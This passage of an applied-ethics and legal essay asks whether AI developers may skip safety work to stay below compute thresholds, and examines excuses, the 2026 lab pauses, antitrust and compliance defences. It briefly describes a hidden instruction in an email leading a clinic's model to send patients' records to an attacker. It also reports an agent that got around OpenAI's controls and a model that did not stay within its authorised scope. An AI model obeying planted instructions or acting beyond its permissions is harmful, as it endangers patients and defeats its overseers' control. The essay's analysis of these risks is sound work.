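Contractarians explain obligations through agreements that people make or would make. Heath discusses David Gauthier's 1982 argument that moral constraints would be pointless and even harmful in a perfectly competitive market. No such market exists, so the argument can't justify much in practice. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two scholars of corporate law, argued more practically that managers owe special loyalty to shareholders because shareholders can't protect themselves by contract, while customers, lenders and suppliers mostly can. A hospital that buys an AI model can protect itself fairly well this way, by demanding test results and a warranty. But if another customer uses the model to attack a hospital, the patients there have no such protection, because they have no contract with anyone involved.

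A better reply is that a firm may make things worse by holding back alone. If careful labs accept extra costs, careless ones may take their customers, and the public may end up with less safe models. Applbaum distinguishes this from the weaker claim that someone else would have done the same. He grants that the stronger claim would justify a good deal if true, but he doubts that it holds for the practices he examines. It doesn't seem to hold in the hospital example either, because the extra $6 million is 1% of the lab's yearly revenue, and paying it would hardly have driven customers to a more dangerous competitor.

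Friedman could also reply that nobody appointed managers to decide what a law is for. If firms may act on their own reading of its purpose, some will choose the reading that suits them. This reply is strong when people disagree about how to balance benefits and risks. For instance, publishing a model's weights lets anyone run it, which helps both researchers and criminals, so a firm might reasonably let the legislature decide whether to allow publication.

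Having followed the rules is a weaker defense when the legislature hasn't made the decision. California's legislature put off addressing the risks from smaller companies' models and relied partly on developers to take care themselves. So a lab below the threshold is doing what the legislature hoped for when it pays for a worthwhile safeguard.

### Three choices compared

The three writers did not discuss these choices, so the table applies their arguments to them.

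| Choice | Friedman | Heath | Applbaum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using less compute because it is cheaper | Permissible | Permissible, because the saving is real | Permissible, because it wrongs nobody |
| Dropping safety training to stay below a threshold | Permissible only if it also meets ethical custom | Wrong, because it shifts a cost to outsiders and games the rule | Wrong unless the people at risk could reasonably accept it |
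| Withholding a known danger that no rule requires the firm to disclose | Wrong if it amounts to deception | Wrong, because it exploits buyers' ignorance | Probably wrong, because it is close to deception |

Suppose a lab plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its engineers then find a way to get the same model with 8 × 10²⁴. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, this saves about $25 million. It also takes the model below the European threshold. The lab may be pleased to avoid the duties, but that doesn't make the choice wrong, because the saving comes from using fewer chips and doesn't burden anyone else. But the model is just as dangerous as it would have been with the larger run, so the lab should still test it as carefully.

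Dropping the safety training saves money only by leaving the model more dangerous. The hospital lab would be partly justified if the expected harm were below the $6 million cost of the training and the duties, and if it had no safer way to avoid the duties. But it could have shortened its main run slightly, which would have left room under the threshold for the whole round of safety training. Its rivals also stop below the threshold, but they could have done the same, so their choice doesn't justify the lab's.

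Failing to disclose a danger is wrong for a different reason. It stops other people from protecting themselves. Suppose 300 clinics use a lab's model to sort their email, and the lab discovers that a hidden instruction in a message can make the model send patients' records to an attacker. Fixing the flaw will take four months, during which it is expected to cause $15 million in harm. Each clinic could avoid the danger by switching off the email feature, at a cost of $2,000, or $600,000 for all 300. No rule requires the lab to tell the clinics, and it says nothing because it fears losing contracts.

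Carr would have counted this as fair play, since according to Kirkpatrick he listed "concealment of pertinent facts" among the ordinary forms of bluffing. That view is wrong here because clinics that don't know about the flaw can't judge whether to keep using the model. In Kirkpatrick's own example, by contrast, a buyer may keep her highest price to herself because the seller has no right to know it and can still refuse a bad offer. Friedman's view is less clear, because he ruled out deception without saying when silence becomes deceptive. But the lab is clearly being deceptive if it advertises the model as safe for medical records or evades a clinic's question about security.

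The duty to disclose has limits, because publishing the exact instruction would help attackers. The lab could instead warn the clinics, switch off the feature and publish the details after the repair. Companies that find flaws in ordinary software often do something similar.

### When the firm knows more than the regulator

The first premise is weakest when a developer knows about a danger that the regulator doesn't. Suppose a regulator believes a type of model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $4 billion in harm. The expected harm is $400,000, so the regulator reasonably decides not to require a $3 million safeguard that would prevent the harm. A lab then tests its own model and finds the chance is 1 in 100, which makes the expected harm $40 million. The lab now knows the regulator's decision rests on a false estimate, so it should buy the safeguard even though no rule requires it.

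Friedman's own reasoning supports this. He doubted that executives could do good by fighting inflation, because knowing how to run a company doesn't make someone an expert on inflation. A lab's managers, however, are experts on their own model and may be the only people who have seen its test results. They still don't have to act on every suspicion. They should run another test after one odd result, and add a safeguard or delay the model if several tests confirm a danger.

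Heath adds that firms shouldn't oppose rule changes that would correct a market failure, as American carmakers did when they lobbied against mandatory seat belts. If a lab knew its model was dangerous and fought a rule that would have required a safeguard, the absence of that rule would be a very poor justification for omitting the safeguard.

The lab can strengthen its position by giving the regulator its results. If the regulator studies them and still decides the safeguard isn't worth $3 million, the lab can fairly say that a public body has considered this particular risk and accepted it. Applbaum would still ask whether the people at risk could reasonably accept it too. If the lab keeps the results to itself, it is relying on a judgement the regulator never made.

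## Whether incentives excuse a developer that chose wrongly

Suppose the hospital lab gives up its justification and admits that it should have run the safety training and that it wronged the patients by skipping it. It can still ask people not to blame it, or to blame it less, because the compute threshold put it under pressure. This is an excuse, and its strength depends on how hard it would have been for the lab to do the right thing.

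### Fair opportunity and duress

In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) build on Hart's work to argue that we can fairly blame people only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. This requires normative competence, which is the ability to recognise what is wrong and act on that judgement, and situational control, which means circumstances that let them use this ability. Someone with a severe mental illness may lack normative competence, while someone whom robbers force to drive a getaway car is competent but lacks situational control.

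The lab knew of the danger and controlled its own training runs, so it was competent. Any excuse must therefore rest on its situation, and the standard excuse of this kind is duress.

Duress sometimes justifies an act and sometimes only excuses it. If robbers threaten to kill a driver's daughter unless he drives for them, he is justified in driving, because her death would be a worse evil than his part in the theft. If the threatened evil is serious but smaller than the wrong he commits, he has at most an excuse, and only if the pressure was more than a person could or should be expected to resist. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US criminal law, the defence applies only if a person of reasonable firmness would have been unable to resist, and people responsible for their own predicament cannot use it.

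The legal defence of duress would not help the lab, because the Code recognises only threats of unlawful force against a person. On Brink and Nelkin's wider moral account, natural forces can excuse too, as in Aristotle's example of a captain who must throw valuable cargo overboard in a storm. They also allow partial excuses, so economic pressure might reduce the lab's blame.

Brink and Nelkin also consider whether competence and pressure interact. If a wrong is obvious and the pressure to commit it is low, someone may need less competence to be fully responsible. The hospital lab didn't need much insight to recognize the wrong, because its own staff had warned it.

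In *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, Husak (2025) objects that Brink's theory fails to account for ignorance of wrongdoing. A manager might know all the facts about a model and sincerely believe, as Carr did, that business has no ethics beyond its legal rules. If Husak is right, this belief could affect how much the manager is to blame, even though he had a fair opportunity to act well. But he would have to show that he held the belief when he made the decision and didn't adopt it after the patients died.

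### How much refusing has to cost

A developer that says it couldn't afford the safer choice may mean that it would have made less money, fallen behind its rivals or gone bankrupt.

Lost profit is the weakest of these excuses. The training round and the duties it triggered would have cost the hospital lab $6 million, or 1% of its yearly revenue. If robbers had offered the getaway driver money instead of threatening him, nobody would excuse him on the ground that refusing would have left him poorer. Although the lab faced a cost rather than an offer, the duties were lawful and applied to every developer above the threshold, so meeting them would not have deprived the lab of anything it had a right to keep.

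Losing market position can be more serious. Suppose the extra training would have delayed the model by two months, and a rival would have used that time to win contracts worth $90 million a year. The lab would have lost 15% of its revenue, perhaps for good. We still expect other businesses to accept such losses. A restaurant with contaminated water has to close until the water is safe, even if some regulars never return. If it stays open and poisons people, the owner's fear of losing customers might reduce our blame slightly, but it wouldn't excuse the decision.

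The threat of bankruptcy comes closest to duress. Suppose a start-up with 40 employees has $8 million in cash and spends $2 million a month. Fixing a safety problem will take five months, and the company cannot sell its product until then. Unless someone lends it money, it will run out after four months, and its staff will lose their jobs and its founders their savings. If it releases the model anyway and someone is hurt, many people would blame it less than they would blame a rich company that did the same.

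There are still good reasons to limit this excuse. A company can fail without anyone dying, its investors knew they might lose their money, and most of its engineers can find other work. The start-up may also be responsible for its own predicament. If it planned its spending as if every safety test would go well, it resembles the person to whom the Model Penal Code denies the defence. The excuse also weakens as the danger grows. If the company's failure would cost its owners and staff $20 million, that might partly excuse a release with $30 million in expected harm to strangers, but hardly one with $400 million.

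An employee may have a better excuse than the firm. An engineer on a work visa who is told to approve a dangerous release could lose her salary and have to leave the country if she refuses. The firm can't use the same excuse, because the firm is making the threat.

### Whether an appeal to incentives can excuse anything

Some people think these distinctions concede too much. In his 2018 essay *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*, the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni complains that scientists use career pressure to excuse sloppy work. His first objection is that one can excuse anything this way. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who fabricated data for more than 50 publications, blamed the pressure to publish, but his colleagues faced the same pressure and didn't invent data. Yarkoni infers that scientists can resist incentives when they think the wrong is bad enough, and that they blame the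 system for smaller wrongs because it is easier than taking responsibility.

He also doubts that the incentives are as strong as people say. Scientists rarely have data showing that honest work would hurt their careers. He guesses that cutting corners might raise a young researcher's chance of a permanent post from 7% to 11%, so most of those who do it will still fail to get one.

A commenter, Rohin, answers Yarkoni's essay point by point in *Tal Yarkoni*, a discussion on LessWrong. He notes that scientists did not accept Stapel's attempt to blame incentives, so the case doesn't show that such an appeal can excuse anything. Rohin thinks Yarkoni demands evidence that people seldom have for ordinary decisions and offers no data of his own. He also argues that we should most expect people to follow incentives where competition is fierce. He suggests that, for those who do become professors,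 following incentives might have raised their odds of doing so from 20% to 80%.

Rohin mainly objects that there are too many bad incentives for anyone to resist them all. He thinks people should conform to most of them and push back in a few chosen areas. Another participant largely agrees but makes exceptions for institutions that seek the truth and for those that handle highly dangerous technologies. AI developers fall under the second exception, and several are partly research organisations too. The exception for dangerous technologies is sensible because the reason for conforming is to save effort for the most important cases, which include safety decisions at a firm whose main product might kill people.

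The economist Bryan Caplan goes further than Yarkoni in *Blame Everyone*. His argument has three premises:

1. If you could have done right but did wrong, you are blameworthy, however predictable your choice was.
2. If an option is in your "budget set", meaning that you have the means to take it, you can take it.
3. An incentive can make you take an option only if the option was already in your budget set.

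Caplan gives the example of an alcoholic who would give up drink to avoid a century in prison. He concludes that the alcoholic was able to stop all along, since incentives lead people to use abilities they already have. By the same test, if a $50 million fine for skipping the training round would have made the hospital lab run it, then the lab could have run it without the fine.

Brink and Nelkin reject a similar argument about people with compulsions. Someone with agoraphobia might leave her house only if she would otherwise die. This doesn't show that she could leave for a wedding, or that we should blame her for staying home. Their reply works well for phobias, but it doesn't help a developer that says it weighed $6 million against $2 million and chose the cheaper option. A firm that responds so precisely to small changes in cost clearly has control over its choices, so evidence that its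 choice was rational weakens any claim that it couldn't help itself.

Caplan's first premise is still too strong. The getaway driver might refuse to drive if someone else threatened him with something even worse, so he could have refused. Yet we don't blame him much for giving in to a gunman. Caplan allows for this by telling readers to consider extenuating circumstances, but his three premises don't settle which ones count. Brink and Nelkin address this by holding that a person is to blame only if he could have done right and we could fairly expect him to bear the hardship of doing so.

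Yarkoni's claim therefore needs narrowing. An incentive alone doesn't excuse a wrong, because almost everyone who does wrong expects to gain from it. The prospect of a very heavy loss can excuse a wrong at least partly, but a developer that relies on this excuse must show what it would have lost by refusing. The hospital lab's own figures show that it could afford to refuse.

### Whether a rival would have done it anyway

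A developer may instead say that its choice made no difference, because a less careful company would otherwise have released something just as dangerous. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist wishes his country wouldn't do such research, but says that an equally competent scientist would take the job if he refused.

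Anyone who argues this is taking back the admission that the lab chose wrongly, by claiming that its choice caused no additional harm. Strictly, that isn't an excuse, because a rival's plans don't make it any harder for the lab to run its training round. The claim also needs evidence. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the gang would have done the same damage with a rival's model. The hospital lab's choice then added 20% of the $40 million in expected harm, or $8 million, which is more than the $6 million it saved. The lab would have to be more than 85% sure that the gang would have used a rival's model to do the same damage before the added harm fell below the savings.

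The argument that a competitor would have done the same also works equally well for every company. If two labs are each confident that the other would release a dangerous model, both can release one and say that they made no difference. Each lab's excuse then relies on the other's willingness to do wrong, and patients who are harmed have nobody to hold responsible.

In Glover's well-known example of harms too small to notice, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. Later they have doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have done no harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm. Likewise, a lab can't dismiss its contribution to a rise in hacking just because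 20 other labs contributed as much.

### The pledge that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed its safety policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

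This is the earlier argument that holding back alone can make things worse, and if true, it would justify continuing. Whether it is true depends on what Anthropic would do with its position at the frontier, how much less careful its rivals are, and whether a pause by one company would lead others to pause too. Outsiders can't easily check any of these, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answers. But removing a pledge is different from releasing an unsafe model, and no public evidence connects any harm to the change.

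The pressure came from competitors rather than a legal rule, so Anthropic can't cite it in a rational-response defence unless a regulator caused the competition. California's penalty for breaking a published framework might have been another reason to drop the pledge, but Anthropic didn't give it as a reason, and the penalty is small.

### What the pauses of 2026 showed

Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. After the attack on Hugging Face described earlier, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that OpenAI slowed other development and paused work on its next model, Astra. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused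 its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI stopped a wider range of training and testing on its most capable models after another agent got around its controls. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding the model back after a test found a danger is close to what the hospital lab should have done.

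These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop for some weeks without ruining itself. Both companies had filed confidentially for stock market listings that summer, at valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* on the French technology site Clubic. Their finances were far stronger than those of the start-up that would run out of cash in four months.

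This evidence is limited, because the pauses lasted weeks rather than years, and a smaller lab might lose its customers in a pause that OpenAI could easily survive. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped after serious public failures, when carrying on might have hurt them more than stopping. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that companies may also become cautious before a stock market listing. But an excuse depends on whether the safer course was available and affordable, so it matters little whether the companies paused out of conscience or prudence.

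The August pauses also came before any public plan for a joint slowdown. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing three steps. Holland & Knight describe the first as placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. The second step, in which companies would coordinate the pace of development, is the one that may be illegal.

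### Antitrust law as an obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't apply to a lab that decides on its own to delay its next model by three months, but if three labs agree to delay their models together, a court might see competitors restricting output, as cartels do. Holland & Knight warns that existing exemptions, including one for joint research, would only partly protect such an agreement.

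Antitrust law is therefore a better basis for an excuse than a compute threshold, because it may forbid a safe choice, whereas the threshold only made one more expensive. A lab that would slow down if others did, but cannot lawfully ask them to, has a fair complaint against the rule.

Experts disagree about how much antitrust law forbids. Bergmayer thinks antitrust economists will look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He says the labs should have talked about developing joint safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition. He considers them protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits some limits on competition that a legitimate joint project needs.

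The law can also punish companies for agreeing to be less safe. Clubic cites European carmakers that worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers that agreed to stop at the legal minimum could face similar claims. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, says an agreement among labs not to deploy safety measures could expose them to charges of manipulating quality.

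The US government has shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October 7, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

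Officials did offer the labs some help under existing law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the antitrust division, promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern, and that the Justice Department was considering new guidance. The two antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. That statement would cover two labs that warn each other about a way to defeat their safeguards, but it doesn't clearly cover an agreement about when to release a model.

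Private lawsuits are a separate risk, because official guidance doesn't stop customers from suing. A suit reported in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The law remained unsettled in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough or agencies needed to give clearer guidance.

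For now, antitrust law gives a developer a reasonable excuse for not joining an agreement on pace, especially if it asked the Justice Department for advice first. It doesn't excuse a lab for failing to fix its own model or delay its own release, because a lab can do either alone. The hospital lab, for example, didn't need anyone's agreement to run its training round. Antitrust law also doesn't excuse a lab for failing to share a technical warning, because the 2014 statement supports sharing one.

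### An excuse of the firm's own making

The Model Penal Code's refusal to help people who caused their own predicament has a parallel in political philosophy. In his 1991 lectures *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, G. A. Cohen asks who is entitled to use an argument. His example is the case for paying a kidnapper:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. The kidnapper won't return this child unless the parents pay him.
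3. So the parents should pay him.

A friend of the family could offer this argument as sensible advice. The premises are just as true when the kidnapper offers it, but he discredits himself because he is the one making the second premise true. The parents can ask him why he won't return the child without payment, and he has no acceptable answer.

Cohen used this to criticise a defence of the British government's decision to cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders said that talented people would work harder at the lower rate and that the poor would benefit. Cohen accepted this for the sake of argument and imagined a rich person saying it to a poor one. The poor person could ask why the rich one would work less if the rate went back up. Cohen calls this the interpersonal test. He says a policy has a comprehensive justification only if any member of society could use the same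 argument to justify it to any other member, which requires that the behaviour the argument predicts is also justified.

Many philosophers resist Cohen's conclusion about pay. *Incentives, Offers, and Community* (Frye 2017) defends incentives against Cohen's charge that they conflict with community. People may be entitled to ask for more money before they work harder. That dispute doesn't affect the hospital case, since the lab has conceded that skipping the training was wrong. The test is useful here because it shows when a fact that might excuse one developer can't excuse another.

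Suppose the hospital lab tells the patients' families that the threshold made safety training too expensive. The families could ask who wanted the threshold to work that way. If the legislature chose it without the lab's involvement, the lab can truthfully say so, but it still has to explain why $6 million was too much. If the lab lobbied for that counting rule because it would catch its rivals, the lab helped create the pressure it now complains about.

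The argument about rivals can fail the test too. In 2025, OpenAI made its safety requirements depend partly on what its rivals release. Anthropic made its pause depend on having a lead. Each company says it may have to carry on because its rivals will, but each also puts that pressure on its rivals. This doesn't defeat the argument, because neither company caused the whole race, but each should have to explain what it did to slow its own part in it.

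### What developers asked for

Developers have tried to influence most of the rules discussed so far. The table gives their public positions and the reasons they stated.

| Rule | Developer's position | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | OpenAI opposed it | The federal government should regulate frontier safety, and the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California |
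| California SB 1047 | Anthropic asked for amendments, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | The science of testing was too young for prescriptive rules |
| New York RAISE Act | Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised the 2025 bill; OpenAI and Anthropic supported the version signed that December | Large fines for minor breaches could hurt small companies |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Meta refused to sign; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed | Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act |
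| California SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with the EU code or a federal agreement | OpenAI wanted to avoid duplicate requirements |

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code to show how they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way, so refusing to sign isn't the same as opposing the Act.

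OpenAI's warning about talent leaving California is the closest match to Cohen's tax example. An economist could properly warn a legislature that engineers might leave, but a company that employs many of those engineers and helps decide where they work is partly predicting its own behaviour. A legislator could fairly ask OpenAI whether it would move to avoid a safety rule, and why.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a similar case from Europe. In its comments on the draft AI Act, Google said that developers should prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, and that doing so would make it difficult to show compliance with the Act's dataset rules or to give regulators direct access to the data. Google may have been right to recommend these technologies, since they can protect people's privacy. But if a company chooses a technique partly because it keeps data away from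 regulators, it can't later use the technique as an excuse for not showing them the data. Yew and Judge argue that a protective technology can also help a company avoid or change a rule.

Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is mixed. One amendment it sought removed the state attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had occurred. Anthropic preferred that companies choose their own methods and be punished if they caused harm. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's view that the "nascency" of AI testing was a reason not to make laws too prescriptive too early. This was a serious reason, but the amendment would also have let a careless lab avoid such a suit as long as it was lucky enough not to cause a catastrophe. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no developer has been able to use that gap.

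The campaign against New York's RAISE Act shows why it matters who did the lobbying. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, and objected to a patchwork of state laws. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation doesn't prove OpenAI's position. But if OpenAI later blamed a weakness in the law, critics could still fairly ask about its president's role.

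### Opposing a bad rule and asking for a weak one

A developer can oppose a rule without wanting less safety. Suppose two labs write to a legislature about how it counts compute. The first tries to remove a bad incentive. It warns that counting refusal training will tempt labs to skip it, and proposes an exemption that auditors can check. The second tries to create a bad incentive by asking for a higher threshold so that its own next model will escape regulation, and it doesn't mention test results showing that this model is dangerous.

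If both labs later skip safety training to stay below the threshold, Cohen's argument counts only against the second, because the first didn't help to create the rule. But the first lab's letter proves that it knew the rule might tempt it to skip the training, and knew that doing so would endanger people. The lab deserves credit for the warning, though it is still to blame for not following its own advice.

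Real lobbying is often harder to classify. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends ways to count training compute. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, and its members benefit if fewer operations count. The brief recommends leaving out recomputation, in which a developer repeats part of a calculation to save memory. In ordinary training, the model's first pass through the data takes about 2 × *P* × *T* operations and correcting its parameters takes 4 × *P* × *T*. Repeating the whole first pass raises the total from 6 to 8 × *P* × *T*. For the 100-billion-parameter model used earlier, counting the repetition raises the total from 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations to 1.22 × 10²⁵, which puts the model over the European threshold.

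The Forum argues for leaving out the repeated operations because they save memory and don't make the model more capable. This is a good reason whoever gives it, and the Commission's formula leaves them out too. The Forum's case for leaving out discarded versions, that information from them isn't explicitly part of the final model, is weaker. If a lab trains three versions with 4 × 10²⁴ operations each and keeps the best, the lab probably learned something from the two discarded versions, but the count includes only a third of the operations.

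Another of the Forum's recommendations would reduce the incentive to skip safety work. It would count the compute for a chat model and a separately trained safety filter separately, so a lab near the threshold could add a filter without pushing its main model over it. The same document therefore contains a well-founded technical exclusion, a doubtful one and one that would help safety, so it makes more sense to judge each request than to ask whether the industry lobbied.

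Developers have also backed stronger rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported SB 1047, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Critics suspect a commercial motive here too. Ferguson said that the companies wanted barriers to entry to protect them from challengers, and Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint, according to The Indian Express. They may be right, since a trillion-dollar company can afford a safety audit much more easily than a start-up can. But a company that helped to pass a strict rule has a weak case for citing the rule's cost as an excuse when it is caught avoiding it.

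## How courts treat a developer that complied with regulation

In the United States, obeying regulations usually gives a developer only partial protection in court. Compliance with a safety law is normally just evidence that a company took care, although breaking one can be enough to prove that it was negligent.

### Breaking a safety law and obeying one

Suppose a law requires labs to encrypt stored copies of their models so that criminals who steal them can't use them. A lab leaves one copy unencrypted, and a gang steals it and uses it to attack a hospital, injuring patients. Unless the lab has a good excuse, a court can treat the violation itself as negligence, under a doctrine called negligence per se. The patients don't have to show that encryption was worth its cost, because the legislature has already decided that. They still have to prove that the violation caused their injuries,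 and normally also that the legislature meant to protect people like them from that kind of harm.

Suppose the lab encrypts its models but posts the password on a page that 3,000 employees and contractors can read. It has obeyed the law and can tell the jury so, but the jury may still find it careless. Schwartz (1997) explains in *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability* that courts treat safety standards as minimum levels of care, and defends this approach.

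A defendant can be negligent even if it complied with a statute. Lawyers usually trace this rule to an 1892 railway case, according to Geistfeld's *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (2014). The railroad had taken the precautions a statute required at a crossing. The Supreme Court held that a jury could still find it negligent, because no legislature could decide in advance how much care every crossing would need.

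A breach of SB 53 would be an awkward basis for negligence per se in the hospital case. The hospital lab stayed below the threshold, so it broke none of the Act's rules for frontier developers. Even if it had, the Act is mainly about catastrophic risks, and the attack was too small to count as one. Courts usually rely on a breach only when the harm is of a kind the law was meant to prevent. Geistfeld argues that they can also do so for other harms, since a precaution worth taking against one risk is worth even more if it also prevents another.

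### When obeying the rules should decide the case

Geistfeld argues that courts should, and generally do, defer to a regulator on any question the regulator has settled. Obeying a rule should therefore defeat a lawsuit only if the regulator considered the same safety question as the court and decided that the precaution the defendant didn't take wasn't worth its cost.

He compares the cost of a safeguard with the expected harm it would prevent, as in the Hand formula. Suppose a regulator looks only at biological weapons and requires a $2 million filter because it prevents $10 million in expected harm. If a court later finds a lab negligent for omitting a $6 million safeguard that would have prevented $30 million in expected harm from cyberattacks, it doesn't contradict the regulator, because the rule was only a minimum.

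But suppose the regulator had studied a $50 million safeguard against both risks, found that it would prevent $40 million in expected harm, and decided not to require it. Its conclusion was

*PL*₁ + *PL*₂ < *B*.

A victim who argues that the lab should have bought this safeguard is disputing the regulator's decision. Geistfeld thinks the court should accept that decision and reject the claim, unless something important has changed since the regulator made it. The table continues the example.

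| What changed after the decision | Cost of the safeguard | Expected harm prevented | Does compliance still defeat the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $50 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Engineers invent a cheaper safeguard | $20 million | $40 million | No |
| The original safeguard falls in price | $30 million | $40 million | No |
| Researchers discover a third risk | $50 million | $55 million | No |

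The company has to prove that the regulator settled the question, because courts presume that a rule sets only a minimum. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement* of product liability law, a court may treat compliance as decisive if the standard is recent and addresses the very issue in the case, and if experts adopted it after a full and fair process.

AI developers could rarely meet these conditions today. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their safeguards but lets them choose which ones to use, so a court would find no official decision that a particular safeguard was too expensive. The legislature also postponed the question of whether smaller models are safe enough, so a lab below the threshold would be wrong to argue that the legislature had already decided they were.

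Changes in knowledge would also defeat the defence of the lab described earlier, whose own tests showed a far greater danger than the regulator had estimated. Even a careful decision about AI may soon be out of date, since new models and safeguards appear within months.

### The Ford Pinto

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* shows what can happen when a company obeys a rule that doesn't cover a danger the company knows about. In 1972, a new Pinto stalled on a California motorway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind at roughly 30 miles per hour. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned.

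The Pinto met the federal fuel-system standard in force when Ford built it. That standard tested frontal crashes, and the government didn't require a rear-impact test until the 1977 model year. But in Ford's own tests, fuel had leaked after a rear impact at 21 miles per hour. According to the California Court of Appeal, improvements costing $15.30 per car would have kept the tank safe in a rear collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

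The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld the result in 1981. It found enough evidence that Ford's managers had known about the danger and put off fixing it to save money. According to Geistfeld, the federal standard was plainly a minimum because it didn't address rear-end collisions.

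The money Ford saved made its decision look worse in court. Punitive damages in California required malice, which included consciously disregarding a probable injury. A calculation showing that it saves money to accept a known danger is good evidence of such disregard. A lab that showed a jury its figures to prove that skipping safety training was rational would risk punitive damages for the same reason.

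### Federal law that blocks a lawsuit

A company can avoid the question of reasonable care if federal law preempts the claim. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and most negligence and product-liability claims arise under state law. Congress can expressly block such claims, or a court can find that they conflict with a federal law or regulation. As Geistfeld points out, defendants prefer this argument because a court that finds preemption must dismiss the claim, whereas the compliance defence depends on the court's willingness to defer.

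Two Supreme Court cases about medical products show that whether compliance protects a manufacturer depends heavily on what Congress wrote. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved this particular device after a detailed safety review, and the medical device statute barred states from adding different safety requirements. The Court held by 8 votes to 1 that a successful lawsuit over the catheter's design or label would impose such a requirement, so Riegel's claims failed.

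In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld Diana Levine's award against the drugmaker Wyeth even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. A clinician had injected her with the anti-nausea drug by a risky method, and the drug entered an artery. She developed gangrene and lost her hand and forearm. The label warned of the danger but didn't forbid the method. Congress had not expressly barred such suits over drugs, and the Court ruled 6 to 3 that Levine's suit didn't conflict with federal law, because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's approval and hadn't shown that the agency would have rejected the change.

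Geistfeld would also ask whether the FDA had compared the existing warning with a stronger one and rejected the stronger one for good reasons. If it had, Wyeth would have had a much better compliance defence. The FDA's approval of the label as a whole didn't show that it had done this.

### Options that a regulator left open

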